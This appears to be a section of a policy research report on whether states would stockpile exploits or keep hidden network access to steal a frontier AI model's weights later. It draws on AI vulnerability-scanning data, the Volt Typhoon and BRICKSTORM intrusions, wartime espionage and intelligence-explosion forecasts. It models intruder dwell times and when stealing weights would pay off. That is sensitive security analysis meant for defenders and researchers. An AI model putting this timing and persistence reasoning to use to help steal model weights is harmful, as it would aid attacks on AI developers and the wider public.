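Anthropic publishes firmer numbers on its own search of open-source software. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Both human reviewers and maintainers limit the pace, and in May Anthropic noted that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

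Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a much less favourable account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That is fewer than 629, probably in part because the ledger withholds details until a disclosure period ends. He also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and found evidence of use by attackers for only two of them. That last figure has little bearing on hoarding, since an exploit held in reserve leaves no trace of use.

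Garrity's point about quality is stronger. Maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's automated scanning service because they did not describe security flaws, and the rest were minor or awaiting assessment. These reports had not gone through the human review used to confirm the 6,009 flaws, so the rejections are mainly a reason to doubt the 37,966 candidates.

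### Whether AI finds the same flaws

A state cannot tell from these totals whether its own exploits are among the flaws found. To judge that, it would need an up-to-date rediscovery rate, which nobody has published. There are signs that the rate has risen. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Anthropic based its old policy on the assumption that a second party was unlikely to find the same bug independently, but it no longer believes this because it sees more rediscovery as models improve. TechRadar describes an academic paper in which publicly available models, under controlled conditions, found some of the flaws attributed to Mythos.

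Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the company's ledger as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity took the rise in duplicates from 2 in September to 1,670 in November as a sign that others were finding the flaws first, but it only shows how often Claude found the same bug again.

The counts are also an imperfect guide to weight theft because they cover common software, which overlaps only to some degree with the particular systems in which AI developers store their models. Anthropic said in May that the open-source projects it was scanning underpinned much of its own infrastructure, and it promised to scan any open-source package it adopted in future. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose products much of the AI industry runs on. But developers also write their own software to control access to weights,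 and none has published how many flaws it has found there or how quickly it fixes them. Patching software would not stop a recruited employee from stealing weights either.

### Use it soon, or replace it

One reading of the evidence is that AI search is quickly reducing the value of stockpiled exploits, which encourages states to use them now to steal today's models. If AI search cuts the Persistence of a home-made exploit from 0.87 to 0.5, and a theft would leave a one-in-ten chance of keeping access, waiting is justified only if the next model is worth about 2.8 times the current one, up from 1.4 times. The pressure to act is greatest once a state learns that somebody has reported its flaw, because the exploit will soon fail whether or not the state uses it. A slow patch then gives the state a last chance to use the exploit.

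The same slow patching also supports the opposing reading. Most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported still have no known patch, so many exploits for them would still work. Attackers will be less able to rely on this from January, when the shorter deadline will make serious flaws public after a month, patched or not. Defenders who know of a flaw can often guard against it without a patch, and a major AI developer should install a patch sooner than most organisations once one exists.

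A better argument is that a state could replace exploits that stop working. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship. The same essay says the public has seen only selected results, with no count of the model's false alarms, so the comparison may overstate Mythos's advantage. Still, Anthropic expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos soon, and a state could then use one to look for new flaws.

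Hausken and Welburn's model implies that a state has less reason to store exploits if they become cheaper to make. Such a state could wait without a reserve, trusting that it could build what it needed once a decisive AI model appeared. Based on BUSBY's median, building an exploit would then delay the theft by about three weeks, plus the time to find a flaw. An attacker with a capable AI model might need less time. The decay of old exploits would therefore gain the defender weeks rather than years.

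A state can count on replacing lapsed exploits only if new flaws remain easy to find. Anthropic expects that using AI to search for flaws will eventually make software far more secure than it is today. If that happens before a decisive model exists, a state that let its stockpile lapse may be unable to build a new one. Nobody knows how many usable flaws remain in the relevant software.

The second reading also assumes that the best-guarded exploits are in code that AI does not search. The 2017 studies offer some support, since private holders seemed to find different flaws from people who reported bugs publicly. But Mythos found the OpenBSD flaw that human searchers had missed for 27 years, so this difference may not protect stockpiled exploits for widely used software. It is more likely to protect exploits for specialised or closed products that no partner has scanned.

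The holder of a stockpile can learn much about how long its exploits stay usable by comparing each month's patches with its own list, which outsiders can't do. A state that began losing exploits much faster in the summer of 2026 would have known before anyone else that waiting had become riskier.

Overall, the evidence suggests that a single exploit in common software is less worth keeping than it was in 2017. This does not mean that states can no longer get in, or that they must steal now. A state with an expiring exploit can use it for a theft, let it go, or use it to enter the developer's network and stay there without taking anything. Entering carries some risk of exposing the exploit, but the access no longer depends on the original flaw remaining open. The risk of waiting then depends on how long an intruder can stay in the network undetected.

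## Volt Typhoon and other long-held intrusions

Volt Typhoon is the best-documented case of a state holding access for later use. The United States and its allies say this hacking group works for the Chinese government, which denies any involvement. The group broke into the networks of American power and water companies, took little apart from login details, and returned over several years to make sure it could still get in.

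Microsoft and five Western governments exposed Volt Typhoon in May 2023. Microsoft traced the group's activity back to mid-2021 and identified targets on Guam, a Pacific island with major American military bases. According to TRT World's *US, allies, Microsoft allege attacks by China-backed cyber actor*, the company had "moderate confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

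### Why the agencies suspected sabotage

In February 2024 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported in a joint advisory with allied agencies, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, that they had confirmed intrusions at multiple organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some victims were small organisations with weak security that served larger ones or important locations. The intruders had kept access to some networks for at least five years, so they were there by early 2019, more than two years before the date Microsoft gave.

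The agencies judged with "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself to disrupt physical services. They thought its targets were unusual for espionage. Its operators also behaved unlike spies, because once they had login details they explored the network and then did very little. The operators kept returning for fresh credentials. They probably copied one victim's central password database from three servers over four years, and they copied another victim's twice in nine months. They also worked their way towards the systems that control physical equipment, and in one confirmed case they had reached one control system and could have moved on to a second.

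All of this is inferred from the group's behaviour. Nobody has published an order or a plan, and the agencies did not report any case in which the group had used its access to shut something down. Still, Dragos, an American company that protects industrial control systems, independently reached the same conclusion. It observed a group it closely associates with Volt Typhoon taking configuration files and alarm data and studying which conditions would make a plant shut down (Dragos, 2026). Its chief executive, Rob Lee, told reporters that nothing the group took was useful as intellectual property (remarks reproduced on SoylentNews). Dragos sells monitoring to utilities and so has a commercial interest in alarming them, but a spy after trade secrets would have little use for shutdown conditions.

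More recent findings suggest that the group has broader aims than it appeared to have in 2024. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, reported that the group had also targeted government bodies, defence contractors, satellite companies and IT firms. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, notes that officials regard its targets as useful both for gathering intelligence and for causing damage. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) lists data theft among the uses of the group's relay network. The group may be holding its access to utilities in reserve while using its access to other targets for spying, in which case its patience depends on the target.

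### Removal and return

In its best-known action against Volt Typhoon, the FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers in December 2023, as The Conversation's *What is Volt Typhoon?* describes. The action did not touch the utilities' networks. The group had been routing its traffic through the routers to hide where it came from. According to Lawfare, this relay network had been running since at least February 2022, and a similar Chinese network called Raptor Train lasted more than four years.

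Before the FBI acted, the group had started to build a second relay network, which Lumen's researchers call Silent Train, and it used this network more heavily afterwards. Its operators assemble a new chain of hijacked devices for each session and then take it apart. Michael Horka, who led the research, said they could build a chain "in less than two minutes", according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Lumen has notified hundreds of victims over three years. It also linked the group to at least four confirmed zero-days in network-management products, so the group was willing to use valuable exploits to get in.

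Removal from the utilities has been slower. Dragos found that Volt Typhoon kept breaking into American utilities throughout 2025. A separate group that Dragos calls SYLVANITE broke in first and handed over the access, which leaves Volt Typhoon's operators free to concentrate on staying. Lee said there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find", according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. He thought several of the largest electricity companies could find and expel the intruders, but many water utilities would never be able to.

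Losing one foothold in this way does little harm to a state that has many others and a team that keeps opening more. The chance that China could disrupt some utilities next year is therefore much higher than the chance that any particular foothold will still work.

### Intruders who started stealing at once

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes an intrusion campaign that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had been investigating since March 2025. The intruders used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM to keep their access. Google attributes the campaign to a group it suspects of links to China. The victims included law firms, technology companies and providers of online software.

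The intruders stayed undetected for an average of 393 days and stole data throughout. They read the email of developers, system administrators and people involved in matters of interest to the Chinese government, and in several cases they downloaded source code. Yoder and colleagues think some of the stolen material was meant to help the group find new zero-days, and that the software providers gave the group a way into their customers' systems.

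The same intruders usually had one main foothold and at least two in reserve. At one company, after the investigation had begun, they planted a copy of BRICKSTORM that was set not to contact its operators until a date months later. This shows that they would wait months to outlast a search, but not that they would wait years for something more valuable to steal.

The breach of F5, an American company whose products manage network traffic for large organisations, followed a similar pattern. F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that a state-backed intruder was in its systems. The intruder had taken some of the source code for F5's main product line and information about flaws F5 had not yet made public, according to The Hacker News' *F5 breach exposes BIG-IP source code* (2025). Attackers can turn details of unpatched flaws into new exploits, so this access could have helped the intruder replenish its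 stock.

F5 said only that the intruders had long-term access. According to Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025), people familiar with the matter said the intruders had been inside since 2023. That would mean they had access for at least 19 months. The same people said F5's staff had failed to follow the security guidelines the company gives its customers. The attribution to China also comes from unnamed sources. TechRepublic's *F5 Hit by 'Nation-State' Cyberattack* (2025) credits it to Bloomberg and notes that Reuters could not immediately confirm it.

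The closest case to an intrusion into research on the scale of a frontier AI developer's is an espionage operation that American officials disrupted in August 2026. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that a Chinese front company had been attacking sensitive American networks since 2018. In September 2024 its hackers used zero-days to enter three of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The FBI had been investigating the group since at least 2019, so an intruder can keep working for years after the authorities learn of it.

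The same team may break into networks for both espionage and sabotage. Dragos found technical overlaps between SYLVANITE, which supplies Volt Typhoon with access, and the group behind BRICKSTORM. Such overlaps can result from shared tools alone. But if one team gains access for both purposes, a state can decide after a break-in whether to use the access for spying or sabotage.

### How long intruders last

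Investigators call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. The figures below come from very different kinds of intrusion.

| Intrusion | Dwell time | What the intruders did | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon, some victims | At least 5 years | Collected credentials, explored | CISA and partner agencies |
| F5 | At least 19 months | Stole source code and details of flaws | Unnamed people, in Claims Journal |
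| SolarWinds | About 14 months | Spied on selected victims | Nevo |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days on average | Stole email and source code | Yoder and colleagues |
| Ransomware in industrial networks | 42 days on average | Extorted money | Dragos |

The BRICKSTORM figure is the most useful for the timing models because it is an average over many investigations. If defenders discover such intruders at a steady rate, an average stay of 393 days means that about 40 per cent of footholds survive any given year. These intruders were stealing all along, so 0.4 is an estimate of Stealth, and Persistence should be higher.

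The estimate is also probably too low, because it leaves out intruders nobody has caught. Suppose, for illustration, that for every foothold discovered after 393 days, another has already lasted 800 days and is still running. The discovery rate is then one for every 1,193 days of access, and the share of footholds that survive a year rises from 40 to 74 per cent. The exploit researchers could correct for this because they had a list of the exploits that still worked, but nobody outside the intruding state has such a list of footholds.

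The five-year figure in the Volt Typhoon case has the opposite bias, because the agencies reported the longest cases. Even if only 40 per cent of footholds survived each year, about one in a hundred would last five years, so a group with hundreds of victims would have a few that old. The figure shows that such long access is possible, but a state planning to wait would be unwise to treat it as typical.

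Monitoring seems to matter a great deal. In 2025, industrial organisations with a good view of their own control systems contained ransomware attacks in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry, according to Dragos. But ransomware criminals must reveal themselves to be paid, so the figures are weak evidence of how soon the same organisations would notice a spy who stays hidden. In many BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders had been inside for longer than the victim kept its logs, so investigators could no longer tell how they got in.

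### An AI laboratory as a place to wait

Volt Typhoon is a weaker precedent than it looks for a state that waits to steal a decisive model, mainly because access to infrastructure has little intelligence value before a conflict, while access to an AI developer would be useful every day.

In peacetime, shutting down a water plant would bring the attacker almost nothing and invite retaliation. By Axelrod and Iliev's test, an attacker with nothing to gain today should hold back, however likely it is to keep its access. Any sensible attacker would therefore have held back as Volt Typhoon did, so its restraint is little evidence of how the same state would behave with something valuable within reach.

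Even without touching the weights, an intruder at an AI developer could read valuable material every day about training methods, unreleased results, plans and security. At the technology companies breached with BRICKSTORM and at F5, the intruders took this kind of material rather than holding their access in reserve. These cases are evidence against a state sitting idle inside an AI laboratory. However, theft makes an intruder easier to catch, so idle intruders are probably underrepresented among known cases.

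A patient state would not have to choose between idleness and stealing the weights, since it could spy quietly and leave the weights until later. Using the rule for two generations from the timing models, suppose that the next model is worth twice the current one, the discount rate is 0.9, and a foothold has a 90 per cent chance of surviving until the next generation if idle. Reading email and code lowers that to 80 per cent, and copying the weights lowers it to 10 per cent. These figures are invented. In units of the current model's value, the state expects:

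- 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 if it stays idle;
- 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.18 if it steals the weights now;
- 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44, plus the value of the email and code, if it spies quietly.

Quiet spying is the best choice if the email and code are worth more than 18 per cent of the current model. That seems plausible for a state with its own AI industry, which could use the stolen methods directly. But if quiet spying leaves only a 40 per cent chance of survival, as the uncorrected BRICKSTORM average implies, the email and code would have to be worth 90 per cent of the model, and the state would do better to stay idle. A state that believes it can spy unnoticed will look like an ordinary thief of secrets, so a developer that finds the intruder will struggle to tell whether it was also waiting for a better model.

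Intruders should also find it harder to stay inside an AI laboratory. Utilities keep equipment for decades, yet Volt Typhoon's operators still had to renew their stolen credentials. A frontier developer adds computing clusters, rewrites its software and changes who has access to what, sometimes within months. It can also afford better security staff than a small water company, which puts it closer to the large electricity companies that Lee thinks can expel intruders. But F5, a security company, failed to notice its intruder for a long time. The BRICKSTORM intruders hid in network appliances that security teams often do not monitor, and AI developers could also leave such appliances unmonitored.

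Saboteurs also have more targets than weight thieves. A state that wants to slow an American military deployment can use any of hundreds of utilities, so it can lose most of its footholds and still have enough. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If a state had an independent foothold in each of five developers and 40 per cent of footholds survived each year, the chance that at least one remained would be about 58 per cent after two years and 5 per cent after five. The surviving foothold would also have to be at the company that built the decisive model. A state could improve these odds by breaking in again, but each attempt would give defenders another chance to catch it.

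The two kinds of attacker also differ in how much control they have over when they use their access. A government planning a war can choose the date, or at least influence it, so it can check its footholds beforehand, replace those that have failed and postpone the operation if too few work. It has less control if a crisis comes unplanned.

A state waiting for a decisive model has no such control, because the developer decides when to train the model and where to store it. The new weights may be on machines that an old foothold does not reach, protected by security controls added since the break-in. An intruder who quietly reads internal email may learn of a training run months before it ends and have time to find a route to the new machines, but an idle intruder would get no such warning. A state that wants to be ready therefore has good reason to spy inside the laboratory before the model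 appears, even though every theft of email or code adds to the risk of discovery.

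## What past espionage shows about waiting and recognition

Waiting was easier for British intelligence in the Second World War than it would be for a state that hopes to steal a decisive model, because its own side would choose the moment it was waiting for. MI5, the British security service, turned some of the German spies it captured in Britain into double agents, who kept reporting to Germany while MI5 controlled what they said. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford don who helped run this "Double-Cross" system, wrote an insider's history of it from the files in 1945, published as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972).

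### Saving the agents for Normandy

Britain's double agents in the Second World War could deceive Germany only after earning its trust, which took months and often years of largely true reports. From January 1941 a committee met every week to decide which facts the agents could give away. The most trusted agent, code-named Garbo, had sent about 400 secret letters and 2,000 long wireless messages by August 1944. The Germans paid him about £20,000 to fund a network of fourteen agents and eleven contacts, in which only Garbo was real.

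While it waited, MI5 used its double agents to catch new spies, learn about German codes and infer German plans from the questions the Germans asked them. It saved the main deception for the invasion of France, and Masterman and his colleagues expected to lose every agent at once by carrying it out.

The Allies could not hide that they would land somewhere between the Cherbourg peninsula and Dunkirk. They wanted the Germans to expect the attack later than planned and further east, near Calais, and then to mistake the real landing in Normandy for a diversion. The agents' main job was to report on a largely invented army group in south-east England. On 9 June 1944, three days after the landing, Garbo reported that the Allies had 75 divisions, when they had about 50, and that none of this army group had taken part. Some seven German divisions that might have gone to Normandy stayed near Calais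 for two weeks. False radio traffic and dummy landing craft supported the same story, and Masterman does not estimate how much the agents added.

MI5 could time all this because the Allied governments chose the date. Its officers did not know the exact day far in advance, but by the end of 1943 they could see that it was close. In the formula for the date of a theft, their recognition lag was zero. They also knew whether the Germans believed the agents, because codebreaking gave MI5 "a real-time check on everything", as the writer Ben Macintyre says in Publishers Weekly's *Double Crossing the Nazis* (2012). A state hiding in an AI developer's network would rarely have as good a check.

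Even with these advantages, the system barely lasted until the landing. One of MI5's helpers, code-named Artist, was a German intelligence officer in Lisbon who knew enough to expose several of the agents. In early May 1944 the Germans tricked him into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany. MI5 had to shut down the agents who had worked with him, who made up one of its three main channels for the deception, and for weeks it did not know whether he had also given away Garbo. A state with several ways into a developer's network runs the same risk that losing one will expose the others.

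Masterman also admits that MI5 wasted opportunities through "a pardonable excess of caution". For years it assumed that Germany had other spies in Britain who could contradict the double agents, but Germany had none. MI5 was also wrong to expect the deception to end the agents' usefulness. In May 1944 an agent called Bronx misled the Germans with a coded telegram about a landing near Bordeaux, yet in March 1945 they asked her to warn them of the next invasion in the same way. MI5 had underestimated the agents' Stealth, so it was more patient than it needed to be.

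At the decisive moment, the Germans relied on agents they had run for years, but their enemy controlled those agents. Similarly, a developer that finds an intruder in its network may leave the access working so it can watch the intruder or plant false material, and the intruder may not be able to tell.

Some writers distrust Masterman's account. Coldspur's blog post *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes John Bryden's complaint that almost everyone accepted it uncritically. Masterman was judging his own work, so his evidence on where the German divisions stayed is more reliable than his explanation of why they stayed there.

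### Axelrod's model of surprise

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) drew on Masterman's book for the model that he and Iliev later adapted to cyber conflict. He treated double agents, cracked codes and new weapons as the same kind of resource, because using any of them risks revealing it.

In his die game, unlike the later one, waiting costs money. The expected winnings he gives match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player, on stopping, collects $3 for each spot on the die. A player who stops at a 3 or better collects $13.50 on average and needs an average of one and a half rolls, which cost $5.25, for a net gain of $8.25. Stopping at the first roll gains $7 on average, and holding out for a 6 loses $3. Waiting had a similar drawback for MI5, which had to give away true information, and has one for a state with a foothold, which uses staff time and takes a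 risk each time it returns to renew its passwords.

Axelrod adds that a state at peace has more reason to use its resource early than a state at war. Important events are rarer in peacetime, so a resource with the same chance of failing every year is less likely to survive until the next one. He also notes that acting once the stakes reach a fixed threshold need not be the best rule in a broader class of models, where each situation can depend on the one before. Successive AI models create situations of this kind.

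### Soviet spies and the atomic bomb

The Soviet Union had to judge the importance of a weapon that other countries were building. In July 1941 a British government committee reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready within a few years. A Soviet agent in London passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October, but Moscow did not act on it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explains that the German army was closing in on Moscow and that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police and intelligence services, suspected a trap because his British agents' material seemed too good.

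The physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov), who was then in military service and had no access to secrets, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred that there was a secret project, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. The museum's profile *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter.

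Flyorov's inference from the missing papers is good evidence that secrecy can reveal a project's importance, but he could infer only that a project existed, not how large it was or when it would succeed. Noticing the gap also took an expert, and Flyorov had already failed to persuade colleagues and officials to restart nuclear research.

Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after news of German work on a bomb arrived from another source. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, read the stolen report that autumn. He was the first reader able to judge it, and he concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

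Soviet agents worked inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation, was there from 1944. In January 1950 he confessed to passing on design information during and shortly after the war (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). He supplied the implosion method, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core, and a sketch of the bomb, according to a summary of Holloway's research by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). An engineer named Oscar Seborer also passed on design information between 1944 and 1946, and historians did not expose him for some 70 years (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

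The Soviet services collected intelligence throughout and held nothing back for a decisive moment. Waiting would probably have gained them little, because each report could guide the next experiment and an agent who had passed on one document could usually pass on another.

This intelligence did not convince Soviet leaders that the bomb was urgent. Holloway puts the Soviet project in early 1945 at about a thousand people or fewer. In May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more for Kurchatov's laboratory, although Fuchs had told them that the Americans were about to test a bomb. An intelligence officer quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York thought Beria still suspected that the reports were bait to make the country waste its resources. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people.

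Nearly four years had passed since the British report reached Moscow. The war with Germany explains part of that gap, so the delay wasn't purely slowness to recognize the report's value. Still, the Soviet intelligence chief doubted his service's excellent sources, while German intelligence trusted sources that its enemy controlled.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Most estimates of how much time the spies saved are between one and two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs alone, according to the 1950 newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists later cited estimates of about two years for the atomic spies together. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

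Nobody can check these figures, because nobody can observe how the project would have gone without its spies. Dean gave his long before the Russian intelligence service released a collection of wartime documents in 1992. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) describes the stolen information in those documents as extraordinarily detailed, but the service chose what to release and had an interest in showing what its spies had achieved.

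Raw materials mattered about as much. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. A Soviet mission had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

### The search for a German bomb

American scientists began to fear in 1942 that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, describes how General Leslie Groves, director of the American bomb project, took over all atomic intelligence in the summer of 1943. He sent a team called the Alsos mission to Europe to find out how far Germany had got. The Americans had believed that Germany was well ahead, but in 1944 they found strong evidence that it was far behind and would not have a bomb before the war ended.

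The whole German nuclear project probably involved about a thousand people. In 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he would need to build a bomb. Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer decided the physicists were not serious. Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg was holding back, had miscalculated or did not try very hard.

American intelligence then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, expecting no Soviet bomb before 1953, almost four years after the Soviets actually tested one. According to Houghton, the government had dismantled much of its wartime intelligence organisation, and analysts had so little information about the Soviet project that they often extrapolated from the American and German ones. Well-informed scientists made the same mistake. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that Arthur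 Compton, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the American bomb, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970.

A patient state could overlook a rival's decisive AI model or mistake an ordinary one for decisive. If it can steal only once, the second mistake is especially damaging. Suppose that one model in ten is decisive, and that the state's analysts recognise 80 per cent of decisive models but mistake 20 per cent of ordinary models for decisive ones. For every hundred models, they would pick out 8 decisive ones and 18 ordinary ones, so only about 31 per cent of their picks would be decisive. These rates are invented, but when decisive models are rare, even fairly good analysts will often choose the wrong one.

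The Alsos team could also follow the Allied armies into captured laboratories and read the Germans' papers, an advantage that a state watching foreign AI developers lacks.

### How far the comparison goes

All three episodes come from one war and the years just after it, and two of them concern the same weapon. They are also famous, and historians would have much less to write about a service that saved an agent for an occasion that never came. Well-known stories of patience can also be doubtful. Axelrod mentions the claim that Britain let the Germans bomb Coventry to protect its codebreaking, and cites two historians who dispute it. Masterman attributed the success of the Double-Cross system to extraordinary good fortune. Because his agents were used to mislead an enemy, their history is relevant to when to use a hidden asset but has little bearing on theft.

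Also, a bomb design is only a set of instructions, unlike a file of weights. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and four years of work to build a bomb. A state with enough chips could use stolen weights much sooner because they are the finished product. A late theft of weights could therefore be worth far more than a late theft of a bomb design, so the Soviet habit of collecting from the start is weaker evidence against waiting than it seems.

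The information Fuchs passed on in 1945 was still useful in 1949, but a stolen model loses much of its value to a competing state once better models exist. This also gives someone stealing weights more reason to wait than Soviet intelligence had.

The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government in a single day what an atomic bomb could do. There might be no such event for AI models, particularly if each is only somewhat better than the last.

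## Arguments over whether one model generation could be decisive

The atomic bomb changed the balance of power between states. Researchers disagree about whether any single AI model could do the same. If none could, a state would have much less reason to save its access for one theft.

The most extreme possibility is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. He thought the leading project's chance of gaining one depended largely on how quickly machines went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project six months ahead would have no serious rival if that took a week, but others could catch up if it took ten years.

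A model could change the balance of power without giving anyone a decisive advantage. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, which gave it a great advantage but not control of the world.

### A model that does AI research

The main argument that one model could matter far more than the one before it is that the new model might be able to do most of the work of building AI. Its developer could then use it to build a better model, which would be better at that work too. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, and they call the sudden acceleration it might cause an intelligence explosion. A thief who stole the model at the start could run the same loop.

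In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would do little for China. He most feared the theft of a model that could replace AI researchers, just before an intelligence explosion. He argued that China could then automate its own research and eliminate any American lead, even if it had been far behind. He thought a lead of even a few months during the intelligence explosion could mean a decisive military advantage.

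*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large an automated research staff could be. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If a model as good as a top researcher took no more computing power to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (the paper's range is 2 million to 200 million). Frontier companies employ thousands. By the same calculation, a thief with a fifth of OpenAI's chips could run 4 million. The thief would have plenty of researchers but might not have enough computing power for their experiments.

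### Whether the loop is strong enough

The loop could also fade out. Better AI speeds up research, but researchers find the easy ideas first, and later ones take more work. Chan and colleagues compare the two effects with a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Earlier work on three areas of AI research gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

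If the average of those estimates is right, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent trends, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Work that takes a year at today's speed would then take about five weeks.

These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the range Chan and colleagues consider 90 per cent likely includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years when developers were adding chips quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from the chips. The 17-month figure also depends on nothing else holding research back. Developers might run short of chips or data, some tasks might resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more.

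Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would already keep accelerating if developers stopped adding people and chips. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. The strength of the loop is the product of three effects:

- how much one extra index point adds to research effort
- how much extra research effort improves algorithms
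- how much better algorithms improve the next model

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the second effect at 1. They estimate the third at 6.5, based on how the index rises with training compute. The loop sustains itself if the product of the three effects is above 1, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

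Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI was not clearly helping engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. But they think the gain per point has been rising, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent jump.

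The threshold could be wrong too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If research effort grew ninefold a year while algorithms still improved threefold a year, the threshold would double to about 31 per cent a point.

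The two papers are compatible because Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues ask about partial automation today. Chan and colleagues accept that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though they think newer systems are probably approaching that point. On this evidence, a state waiting to steal the model that starts the loop had not missed it by September 2026.

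Forecasts of when that model will arrive vary widely. Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the 22 authors, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a November 2026 update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, returned to 2027 as its date for an intelligence explosion. In 2025, by contrast, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029, and a panel of unusually accurate forecasters gave 8 per cent.

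Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such models leave out the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes. In the usual equations, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a finite date, but Ord shows that slightly different equations give faster-than-exponential growth with no such date. He also shows that growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the time per cycle shrinks toward zero. Acceleration would probably end once developers could not shorten the cycle any further.

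The time each model generation takes also determines how much a short lead matters. A rival three months behind is one generation behind if each generation takes three months, but about thirteen behind if each takes a week. Ord warns that short generations could produce a winner-take-all contest between a leader and a rival only a few months behind.

### The case that advantage builds slowly

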